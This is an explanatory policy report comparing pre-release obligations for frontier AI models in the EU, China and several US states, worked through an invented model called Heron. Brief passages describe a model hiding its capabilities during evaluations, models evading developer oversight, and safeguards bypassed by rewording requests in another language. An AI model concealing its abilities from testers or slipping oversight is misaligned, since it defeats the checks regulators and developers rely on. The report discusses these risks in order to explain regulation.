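# Licensing and pre-release obligations for frontier AI models

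## What governments can require before an AI model is released

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude. Since 2023, several governments have begun to impose duties on the companies that develop them before the models are released to the public. Depending on the country, a developer may have to assess a model's risks, publish documents or submit them to an authority, let outsiders test the model, or wait for official approval. The strictest requirement is a licence, without which release is unlawful. Most countries require one for new medicines, but licences for frontier models exist only in proposals, unless one counts China's filing system, which comes close.

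### From training to the public

Training a frontier model takes months on a very large number of chips and produces the model's weights, a file of numbers. The developer's staff usually use the model first. This stage, called internal deployment, can last a long time before anyone outside knows that the model exists. Meanwhile, employees, contractors and sometimes outside experts test the model, and the developer adjusts its behaviour. The developer may then give limited access to chosen customers. Anthropic stopped at that stage with its Mythos model in April 2026, after reports that the model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

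For general release, most leading developers keep a model's weights on their own computers and sell access through an app or a programming interface, so they can still change the model, shut it down or cut off a user. Other models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights, and those copies can't be recalled.

"Before release" is hard to define in law because the stages of developing and releasing a model overlap. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers often use a model on a small scale before deploying it widely, and that some models may never be intended for the public. Thieves can also take a model before its release. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMa model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week people had posted the files on several websites. Models also change after release, as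 users find new ways of prompting them and customers train them further on their own data, so the results of a test passed on launch day soon become slightly out of date.

### Control before release, liability after harm

A government could also set no conditions on release and rely on liability law. Under liability law, an injured person sues and collects damages if the court agrees that the product caused the harm. Senator Josh Hawley argued for this in 2023, at a hearing where colleagues were discussing a new agency. He said agencies usually end up captured by the industries they regulate, and TechYes quotes his alternative: "Why don't we just let people sue you?" The advantages are that liability does not delay the release of harmless models and does not require officials to guess in advance what will go wrong.

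Legal liability works badly when the harm is too large for any company to pay for, or when a criminal caused it using a downloaded copy of the model. Anderljung and colleagues argue for earlier intervention because of three problems: dangerous capabilities can appear without the developer noticing, safeguards on a released model can fail against users who keep trying to get around them, and capabilities spread quickly through open release, imitation or theft. Damages awarded years later fix none of these problems, though the prospect of paying them may make a developer more careful.

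Enforcement by a supervisory authority falls between the two. The authority can fine a developer for breaking a safety rule even if nobody was hurt. The fine comes after the violation, but the rule may require the developer to act before release. Most of the law now in force works this way.

### Five instruments

The instruments below run roughly from loosest to strictest. Filing is hard to place in that order because the word can mean very different things in different statutes.

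| Instrument | Who decides on release | If the authority stays silent | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer | Release goes ahead | The authority must show that a required statement is missing or false |
| Filing | The developer, or the authority if it may refuse the file | Depends on the statute: release goes ahead, or waits for a filing number | The developer must show that the file is complete; where the authority cannot refuse it, any further objection is for the authority to prove |
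| Self-certification | The developer, against requirements in law | Release goes ahead | The developer must hold evidence of compliance; the authority must establish a breach before it fines |
| Third-party certification | An approved outside body | Nothing changes; the outside body's silence is what blocks release | The developer must satisfy the outside body |
| Licence | The authority | No release, unless the statute treats silence as consent | The developer must satisfy the authority |

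Suppose a company has trained a model called Heron and wants to sell access from 1 March. In the company's tests, which were only in English, Heron refused nearly every request for help breaking into computer networks. The company doesn't know that Heron complies with about one in five of these requests when they are in Portuguese.

Under a disclosure law, the company publishes a summary of its tests along with its safety framework. The framework is its written policy on how it assesses severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold. The company's model, Heron, goes on sale on 1 March. Later that month, a researcher reads the summary, tries other languages and finds the flaw. Disclosure helped expose the flaw, but only after release, and the authority has no case against the company because it published nothing false.

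Under a filing law, an official receives the same documents in February and may ask about Portuguese. If the law requires only that her office receive the file, Heron launches on time even if her question is unanswered. If the law forbids launch without a number issued by her office, Heron has to wait for that number, and the filing requirement is effectively a licence.

Under self-certification, signing the declaration without the required evidence becomes a fault. Suppose the law requires tests in every language in which a company markets its model, and the company hasn't tested in Portuguese. Staff checking the requirements may notice the gap before release. Or the company may persuade itself that its English results are representative, sign the declaration and launch. When an inspector later asks for the Portuguese results, the company has none, and the authority can order a correction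 and impose a fine.

With third-party certification, a government-approved testing firm runs its own protocol, which in this case includes Portuguese, and withholds the certificate until the company fixes the model, delaying the launch to May. The outcome depends heavily on who chooses and pays the firm, since a company that can choose its own tester has a strong incentive to pick one that tests only in English.

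A licensing authority would do the checking itself, so developers could not shop around for a lenient evaluator. If it has good evaluators, they would find Heron's flaw before the launch. If it has too few, Heron would still be in a queue after 1 March, along with models that have nothing wrong with them. Anderljung and colleagues, who are open to licensing, treat expert staff as a precondition for it, partly because industry can easily capture a regulator that knows less than it does. Senator Hawley's view on this point is similar.

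The table is ordered only by who controls a model's release on launch day, so it doesn't show how demanding each obligation is. Self-certification backed by a heavy fine may burden a developer more than a filing that nobody reads. If the company had published Heron's weights, a correction ordered in April would not reach copies already downloaded. This is the best argument for moving open-weight models further down the table.

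### Licensing a company, a model or an activity

A licence for AI could cover a company, a product or an activity. Banking law mostly licenses the company. Once a supervisor approves a bank, the bank may offer many products, but the supervisor can withdraw approval if the bank misbehaves. Medicines law also requires approval of each product. Other regimes apply to an activity. In the United States, anyone who wants to test an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate, and most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government, undergo security checks and accept inspections.

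A government can license the company, the model or the activity of training, and the choice determines when the authority first learns of a new model. A company licence might require secure computers and competent risk management, but the company could then sell a model that no official had examined. A model licence requires an examination of the model itself, but by then the developer may have used it internally for six months. A training licence would involve the authority before the model existed, when there was nothing to test and the developer could offer only predictions.

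Anderljung and colleagues distinguish licences for deployment from licences for development, and suggest that the second could complement the first where a model might do large-scale harm. A development licence might require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlines how a country could introduce such licences in stages. Developers would first notify the government of a planned frontier training run. Later they would submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear plants do, and eventually they might need approval to begin. Regulators could also demand more tests or stronger safeguards at a separate "release gate" before wide deployment. Belfield would enforce these rules by making access to large numbers of advanced chips depend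 on compliance. The scheme assumes that capability will keep rising with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and Belfield concedes that the case for it would be much weaker otherwise.

### From the 2023 proposals to the retreat of 2025

Licensing entered American politics with industry support. On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should consider a "combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above a certain level of sophistication (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He also wanted internal and external testing before release. The analyst Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, recalls that Altman's proposed agency would be able to "take that license away". Senators of both parties liked the idea of an agency. The law firm Pillsbury lists the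 Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and the Republican Lindsey Graham.

*Frontier AI Regulation* followed in July. Its two dozen authors included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though the paper does not speak for their employers. It was the fullest early statement of the idea and was more guarded than the hearing. It said licensing is warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and might burden developers of 2023 models out of proportion to the danger. It also admitted that good methods for testing dangerous capabilities did not yet exist, which meant there was hardly any standard for granting a licence.

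Two years later, Donald Trump had returned to office and was dismantling Joe Biden's AI policy. At a Senate hearing on 8 May 2025, Altman used the word "disastrous", but reports differ on what he was rejecting. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) reports that he condemned prior approval by the government, and Wildeford understood him the same way. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, says he was rejecting proposals that developers vet their systems before release. The second reading is much broader, since it would include the testing Altman had recommended in 2023. On either reading, OpenAI had dropped its support for licences.

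The administration later opposed state laws as well, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge them in court. Some federal oversight remained, and by September 2026 OpenAI was putting its Astra model through a voluntary federal review, which Altman called a "productive process" in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

### Two sets of duties in the EU's AI Act

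The European Union went ahead with binding law. Its AI Act contains two separate sets of duties, and people often confuse their dates.

One set of requirements applies to high-risk AI systems, which are classified mainly by their use. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as high-risk areas for stand-alone systems. The high-risk category also includes AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. All these systems must go through a conformity assessment, in which the maker or an outside body shows that the product meets the legal requirements.

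The other set of rules covers general-purpose models, whatever their use. Every provider (the EU AI Act's word for developer) must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. For the most capable models, which the Act classes as having systemic risk, *Article 55* also requires providers to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and secure the model against attack. No official has to approve the release. Providers may rely on a Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance. Those who follow neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. This is self-certification in the table's terms, but with more of the burden of proof on the developer than usual.

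The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market by then. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) sets out.

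The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Union's Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Headlines about a delayed AI Act refer to this change. The Omnibus did not defer the duties for general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe stresses, and those duties matter most to frontier developers.

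In early December 2026 the main regimes in operation are these:

- China, since 15 August 2023: companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the public file with the internet regulator before launch.
- European Union, since 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026: self-assessment for general-purpose models under the AI Act.
- California, since 1 January 2026: disclosure of safety frameworks under the state's S.B. 53. New York and Illinois have approved acts on a similar pattern.
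- South Korea, since 22 January 2026: safety and transparency duties under the AI Basic Act.
- United States, federal level, since June 2026: an executive order under which developers may give the government access to models before release. Participation is voluntary, and no statute requires a licence.

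## Which models and which events trigger the duties

Laws on frontier models mostly identify them by training compute, which a developer can calculate before the model exists. The duties usually start when the model is released. American laws and bills use the same compute threshold, and the European Union's is ten times lower. The triggering event varies more, and a company that uses a powerful model only internally can avoid most of the duties.

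### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate of training compute is C = 6ND, where C is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the model forward to make a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on any one token, and for them N counts only the active ones.

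Suppose that Heron, the invented model from the previous section, has 400 billion active parameters, and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Then:

C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Heron's training compute is above 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but below California's threshold of 10^26. The EU would require Heron's developer to assess systemic risks, while California's frontier law would not apply to the model. To cross California's threshold, the developer would have to train a model of the same size on about 42 trillion tokens.

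The formula is approximate. It leaves out some operations that grow with the length of the text, and it fits reinforcement learning poorly because the model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the better ones. A developer can also estimate the number of operations from the number of chips, their speed and the training time. Training Heron would take about 52 days on 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and running at 40 percent of that speed. An inspector can therefore check one estimate against the other.

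### The thresholds

The AI Act has two training-compute thresholds. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission's working paper had suggested 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), so the final version leaves out many smaller models. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk. A developer may argue that its model does not, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold if it considers the risk systemic.

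California's S.B. 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. That threshold comes from a 2023 executive order by President Biden, and South Korea uses the same figure. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) copies the definition almost word for word but exempts universities in the state that are doing academic research. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) also uses nearly the same definition. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, 2026). It takes effect in January 2027 but does not require developers to have a safety framework until 2028.

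All three states place extra duties on a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers still have some duties. In California, for example, a startup that has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and has $40 million in annual revenue must publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses and supported languages. It must also report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It does not need a safety framework or have to publish a summary of its risk assessments.

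In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would keep the 10^26 figure but add a test based on spending on AI development, according to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*. The bill had not become law by early December 2026.

| Law or bill | Training compute | Money test | Who can change the scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^23 for a general-purpose model; over 10^25 for presumed systemic risk | None | The Commission, which may also designate models below 10^25 |
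| California | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million in yearly revenue for the heavier duties | The legislature, after yearly recommendations from 2027 |
| New York | Over 10^26 | As in California | The legislature; the supervising office may recommend changes |
| Illinois | Over 10^26 | As in California | The legislature; the supervising agency may recommend changes |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Over 10^26 | Large: revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion. Both over 36 months | A new under secretary of commerce, who may only raise the thresholds |

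In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed three models trained with more than 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, according to CSIS. On those figures, the EU's strictest duties, which start at 10^25, reach about six times as many models as the state laws, which start at 10^26. Both counts are probably too low, because leading developers seldom publish their training compute and Epoch can list only the models it has enough information to estimate.

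### When a modified model counts as new

Under the EU guidelines, a company that further trains an existing model is presumed to have made a new model, and takes on a provider's duties, if the further training uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out how much compute the original took, it uses one third of the legal threshold as the cutoff instead. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) adds that the one-third rule is only a presumption and that the Commission judges significant changes case by case.

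For Heron, the one-third threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train it on another 5 trillion tokens. A bank that trains Heron on a billion tokens of its own documents uses 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, 5,000 times less. So the rule will almost never apply to ordinary customers, which was presumably the intention. But the danger of a modification depends little on how much compute it uses. Someone with a downloaded model can train it to stop refusing harmful requests using a tiny fraction of the threshold.

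The one-third rule applies to parties other than the model's original developer. If Heron's own developer trains it further, the Commission treats the result as a later version of the same model, and the developer must keep its risk assessment up to date.

The state laws instead add up all the compute. California's law counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. Heron would become a frontier model once its developer had used another 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP on it. A startup that downloads someone else's frontier model and adjusts it slightly does not seem to become a frontier developer, because the definition covers those who have themselves used, or intend to use, enough compute to reach the threshold.

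The three states require a new transparency report when a developer releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but none sets a numerical threshold for "substantially". Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a change qualifies. A company can write itself a lenient test, but it must publish the test and follow it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, both federal proposals would let the government set the criteria, the FRONTIER Act within 180 days and the Great American AI Act (a discussion draft from June 2026) through the Secretary of Commerce.

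### Release, deployment and internal use

Suppose the company trains a successor, Heron 2, with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which puts it above every threshold in the table. Training ends on 1 September. The company's engineers use Heron 2 to write code and run experiments for six months, and the company starts selling access on 1 March.

In the EU, most duties depend on placing the model on the market, which means first supplying it in the Union as part of a business, whether for money or free. But a developer must notify the Commission much earlier, within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice*. The notice for Heron 2 would therefore be due before training ended. The Commission also counts a model's life from the start of its main training run, so a developer that plans to sell in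 Europe should be assessing risks throughout the six months.

If the company never offers Heron 2 in Europe, very few of these duties apply. Recital 97 of the Act, an explanatory passage, exempts models that a company uses only for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Using Heron 2 to screen job applicants in Europe would fall outside the exemption. Using it to design Heron 3 is harder to classify. The Commission could argue that the work is essential to a future product, but the company could reasonably argue that it is research.

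The three state laws use the word "deploy", which covers letting outsiders use a model, alter it, copy it or build it into other software. Giving Heron 2 to twelve banks for their daily work counts, even if nobody else can buy it, but giving it to a testing firm for evaluation does not. A developer therefore cannot avoid the transparency report by selling to only a few customers. No report is due from September to March, because Heron 2 has no outside users in that period.

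Large developers have some duties during those months. Their safety frameworks must cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally" (the laws do not define "extensively") and the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, while New York and Illinois require the agency to agree to the change. By March, officials might have received two confidential summaries about Heron 2, but California's law gives them no power to stop the company from using it.

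The revenue test makes this weaker still. A startup that has raised $3 billion but has no revenue is not a large frontier developer, so it has no duties on internal use, even though a company with no customers is the most likely to keep its best model to itself. The Great American AI Act would go further and exempt any developer with revenue of $50 million or less from all its frontier duties. The FRONTIER Act's spending test comes closer to covering the right companies, but the Act also requires revenue of more than $50 million. California could still narrow the gap. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices the state faces in implementing the law.

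New York and Illinois have another rule with a much earlier trigger. A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. As written, the rule covers Heron 2 from its first day of training. The statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, so officials learn early who is training frontier models but nothing about the models themselves. The Illinois act gives the agency no power to reject a statement on safety grounds.

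Of these texts, only the FRONTIER Act would let the government interrupt internal use. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend that use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would need information from inside the company to make that finding, most likely from the company's own reports, its auditors or an employee.

### Open-weight models

The AI Act exempts developers of some open-weight models from preparing the technical documentation that other providers keep for the authorities and for companies building on the model. To qualify, a developer must license the model for anyone to use, modify and distribute, and must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. Many models that people call open do not qualify, for instance because their licences prohibit commercial use. Developers of qualifying models must still meet the Act's duties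 on copyright and training content.

The open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Heron's training compute is above 10^25 floating-point operations, so even if its developer published the weights, it would have the same duties as a competitor that sells access.

The state laws have no exemption for open-weight models, and their definition of deployment, which includes copying and modification, clearly covers publishing the weights. However, the developer may publish its transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deployment. This is tolerable if the developer can still withdraw access when a reader finds a serious problem, but not with open weights, which can't be recalled. Requiring the report a few weeks before the weights are published would be a modest change that gives outsiders a chance to object before release.

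### How well compute measures danger

Critics have good reasons to distrust compute as a proxy. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a competitor could match Heron two years later with 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a similar objection when he vetoed S.B. 1047 in 2024, writing that smaller models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" (CSIS has the full passage). Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes that bill as a stricter version of the present law.

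Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, causes a similar problem. Training a model with 30 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fifth of the EU's threshold. The AI Act also counts the compute used to generate training data. But even if Heron generated all 10 trillion tokens, at two operations per active parameter for each token, that would add only 8 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the total to 9.8 × 10^24, still slightly below the threshold.

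The New York State Senate first passed a bill that covered both frontier models and models distilled from them, if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. Legislators later removed the clause on distilled models. CSIS suspects they realised that other techniques could also produce small, powerful models, which a rule about distillation would not cover.

A third problem is that the laws count only the compute used to make a model, not the compute it uses after training. Heron needs about 8 × 10^11 operations to generate one token. If a user lets it reason for a million tokens instead of a thousand, it uses a thousand times as much compute on the question and may solve problems that it would otherwise fail, but its legal status doesn't change.

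The AI Act in a sense already regulates by capability, since its legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities" and the compute figure only creates a presumption that it does. The American federal review programme uses a classified cyber benchmark. Capability tests are hard to apply early, because a developer has to train and test a model before it knows what the model can do. The results also depend on how hard the testers try, and if a high score brings new duties, the developer has a reason to test less thoroughly.

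California's law requires the state's technology department to review the definitions every year and to prefer ones that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers determine before training whether the law will cover them. Compute fits these criteria better than capability does, and it is hard to think of a capability test that meets them. The Commission gives much the same reason for choosing compute, calling it "straightforward for providers to estimate", as quoted by PPC Land.

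The EU combines a compute threshold, which covers the obvious cases, with a power to designate other models by capability, and this seems better than either test alone. Designation is still likely to come late for a small model that nobody expected to be dangerous, because the Commission first has to hear about it. The state laws are slower. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three, defends mandatory transparency on the ground that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The same problem affects the 10^26 threshold, which the California legislature can change only by passing a new law. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official could raise the thresholds more quickly but could not lower them. Raising them would help if ordinary models all came to exceed 10^26, but it would not bring in a dangerous model below that figure.

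### Regulating the company instead

Another approach is to regulate the companies that build the most advanced models, rather than the individual models. These companies would have to secure their computers, manage their risks and protect employees who report problems, regardless of which models they were training. The duties would cover internal use from the start, and nobody would need to decide whether an update was substantial.

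The state laws are partly company-based, since a safety framework covers all of a large developer's frontier models. But they apply to a company only once it has at least begun to train a model above 10^26 operations. A purely company-based law would drop that condition and might use the FRONTIER Act's figure of $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Spending is a good measure in some ways, because it includes experiments, data and reinforcement learning as well as the main training run, and auditors know how to check it. A Michigan bill, still at an early stage in mid-2026, combines the two approaches. As CSIS describes it, the bill would cover models that cost more than $5 million in compute if the developer spent over $100 million in a year on compute for all its models. This would include powerful models that a rich laboratory trained relatively cheaply.

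A spending test would also misclassify some companies. Unless it were limited to general-purpose models, it would cover a maker of self-driving cars. Both it and the Michigan bill would miss a thirty-person company that distils a frontier model for a few million dollars. Only a test of the model's capabilities would cover that company, and someone would have to run that test before the duties could apply.

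## Risk management before release

Once a law covers a model, the developer usually has to manage the model's risks before release. This means working out what harm the model could do, testing for it, adding safeguards and deciding whether to go ahead. The EU and three American states build this duty around the developer's own safety framework. A law can require a company to have a framework, to follow it, or to make it good enough to keep the risks acceptably low. A company can easily meet the first two requirements with a framework that commits it to very little, so the dispute is mostly about whether the framework is good enough.

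### One risk, step by step, under the EU's Code

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice that deals with systemic risk, gives the most detailed instructions. Independent experts drafted it, and signing is voluntary. Signatories must complete the whole risk management process at least once before placing a model on the market, and must run lighter checks, such as automated tests, during development. Suppose Heron's developer has signed, plans to launch on 1 March and wants to know whether the model would help people carry out cyberattacks.

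The company first writes the framework, which must set out its criteria for acceptable risk, the safeguards it would need at each level of danger, and who is responsible for what. The framework must also forecast when the company expects to build a model more dangerous than any it already has. Management must approve the framework within four weeks of the company notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before launch. The company must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

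Next the company lists the systemic risks. The Code requires the list to include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The company must also look for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights.

For each risk, the company writes scenarios and works out how the harm would happen. In one scenario, a criminal gang with little expertise uses Heron to attack hospitals. The gang has to find a flaw in the hospitals' software, write code that exploits it, get into a network and spread through it. Suppose its chances of managing each step alone, given that it managed the one before, are 30, 30, 60 and 50 percent. Its chance of managing all four is then 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 2.7 percent. If Heron's help raises the chances to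 80, 70, 70 and 60 percent, the gang's overall chance rises to about 23.5 percent. The whole attack becomes almost nine times as likely, even though Heron makes each step less than three times as likely.

Those percentages are guesses until someone tests the model. The Code requires testers to draw out at least as much of Heron's capability as the likely attackers could, which may mean giving it hacking tools, training it further or using a version without safeguards. They must also guard against Heron hiding its abilities when it detects a test. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most such evaluations, and in most cases outside evaluators must also run their own.

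The company then estimates the probability and severity of the harm. If a successful attack costs €200 million, Heron's help adds about €42 million in expected damage for each attempt. Under the Code, the company can instead use a label such as "moderate". This is understandable, since there is hardly any good data for such calculations, but two companies can use the same label for very different risks.

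To decide what risk is acceptable, the company sorts models into risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and the model must not have reached the highest one. Heron's developer might put a model in tier 2 if it can break into a small, poorly defended test network on its own in half of its attempts, and in tier 3 if it can do the same to a well-defended one. Heron succeeds in 38 percent of its attempts on the small network, so it would be in tier 1 without a safety margin. The Code requires a margin because testers may have missed something, the model may improve after the test and safeguards may fail, but it doesn't specify the size. If the company chooses 15 percentage points, the threshold for tier 2 drops from 50 to 35 percent and Heron is in tier 2.

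For tier 2, the company's framework calls for training Heron to refuse requests for help with intrusions, filtering its inputs and outputs, and watching for suspicious accounts. The Code requires safeguards to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, so testers have to attack the safeguards. A competent tester would try other languages and find the flaw in Portuguese, where one request in five gets through. If the attempts are independent, a user who words a request in ten different ways has an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8^10) of getting help at least once. If the model refused 99 requests in 100, the chance would still be about 10 percent. So a high refusal rate is weak protection unless the company also cuts off users who keep trying.

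A thief who copied Heron's weights could remove all its safeguards. The Code therefore requires, at a minimum, security against insiders and against a group of about ten professional hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The developer decides which other attackers, such as foreign states, to expect. A model less capable than one that anyone can already download is exempt from the security rules.

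Under the Code, the company may proceed only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. With the Portuguese flaw, it should judge the risk unacceptable, and it would then have to withhold or restrict the release, improve the safeguards and assess the risk again. It might open Heron to vetted security firms on 1 March and to everyone else in April. The rule applies to developing and using a model as well as to selling it, so in principle it could stop a training run.

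The Code also requires the company to assign responsibility for this process. It presumes that a company complies if a board committee oversees the process, executives such as the head of research are responsible for managing the risks, and another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors them. The monitoring executive must not also run research or product development. Someone, usually with an internal audit team, must also assure the board that the process works. At Heron's developer, the head of product wants to launch on 1 March, while the risk officer has less to gain from the launch. The Code doesn't give the risk officer a veto, so the officer's influence depends largely on whether the board listens.

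Later models can sometimes skip parts of the process. If a cheaper version of Heron scores no higher than Heron on the relevant tests, and the company has no other reason to think it more dangerous, the company can treat it as "similarly safe or safer" and skip new outside evaluations. The comparison can also be with a model that was on the market before the Code came out and never went through the process, as long as the developer knows that model well and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

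### What the state laws require of a framework

California, New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. The required topics are nearly the same in all three states: thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment, security of the weights, incidents, internal governance and the risks of internal use. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) and the Illinois General Assembly's act require a developer to describe how it "approaches" these topics, while the New York State Senate's amended text requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. None of the three prescribes anything like the Code's sequence of steps. A framework stating that a committee decides case by case whether the safeguards are sufficient would arguably satisfy California's law.

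The state laws also cover fewer harms than the Code. They treat a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model also acts without meaningful human oversight. People direct the attack in the hospital scenario, so it seems to fall outside all three laws however much damage it does. Expert help to human attackers counts only if they are making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

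New York appears twice in the table below because its legislature first passed a stricter text.

| Law | Have a framework | Follow it | Make it adequate | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for developers who sign the Code | Yes | Yes | Yes, by criteria that the developer writes and must justify | €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher |
| California | Yes | Yes | No | $1 million per violation |
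| New York, 2025 text | Yes | Yes | Yes: appropriate safeguards and no unreasonable risk | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations |
| New York, as amended | Yes, from 2027 | Yes, from 2027 | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois | Yes, from 2028 | Yes, from 2028 | No | $1 million, then $3 million |

*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) is the source for the Illinois fine amounts. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

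New York's law makes it a violation for a company to break its own framework, even if no harm results. A voluntary promise therefore becomes enforceable once the company writes it into its framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it remains unclear what would count as a violation in California.

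Developers can also change their frameworks. All three laws require them to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. As written, the laws could allow a company to relax its framework on 20 February, release a model on 1 March that the old version would have blocked, and publish its reasons on 20 March.

Illinois is the first state to require a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which requires the company to follow its own framework. A company with very low standards could therefore pass the audit as long as it met them.

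### Does any law require adequacy?

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to "adequately address the risks inherent in frontier AI development". ARI is right about American state law. The California and New York acts both mention a form of adequacy in their opening findings, where the legislatures say that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. But findings explain why a legislature acted and impose no duty on anyone.

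The claim is too strong if it covers Europe. The AI Act itself requires developers to mitigate systemic risks, and a developer that has signed the Code may not release a model whose risks are unacceptable. The developer writes the criteria for acceptable risk, which is ARI's main complaint about frameworks in general. However, it must justify to the AI Office how those criteria ensure that the risk is acceptable, and its safeguards must be "appropriate", which the Code defines as suitable for reducing systemic risk. If Heron's developer had set tier 2 at a 95 percent success rate so that Heron would never reach it, following that framework exactly would not satisfy the Code.

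The AI Office would have to notice the lax tier and be willing to dispute it with a company that knows the model far better. The chairs who led the drafting of the chapter recommended expanding the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 staff and warned that nobody there had the job of following frontier AI developments. With too few experts, the Office would probably check only that a justification exists, and European practice would then be much closer to what ARI describes.

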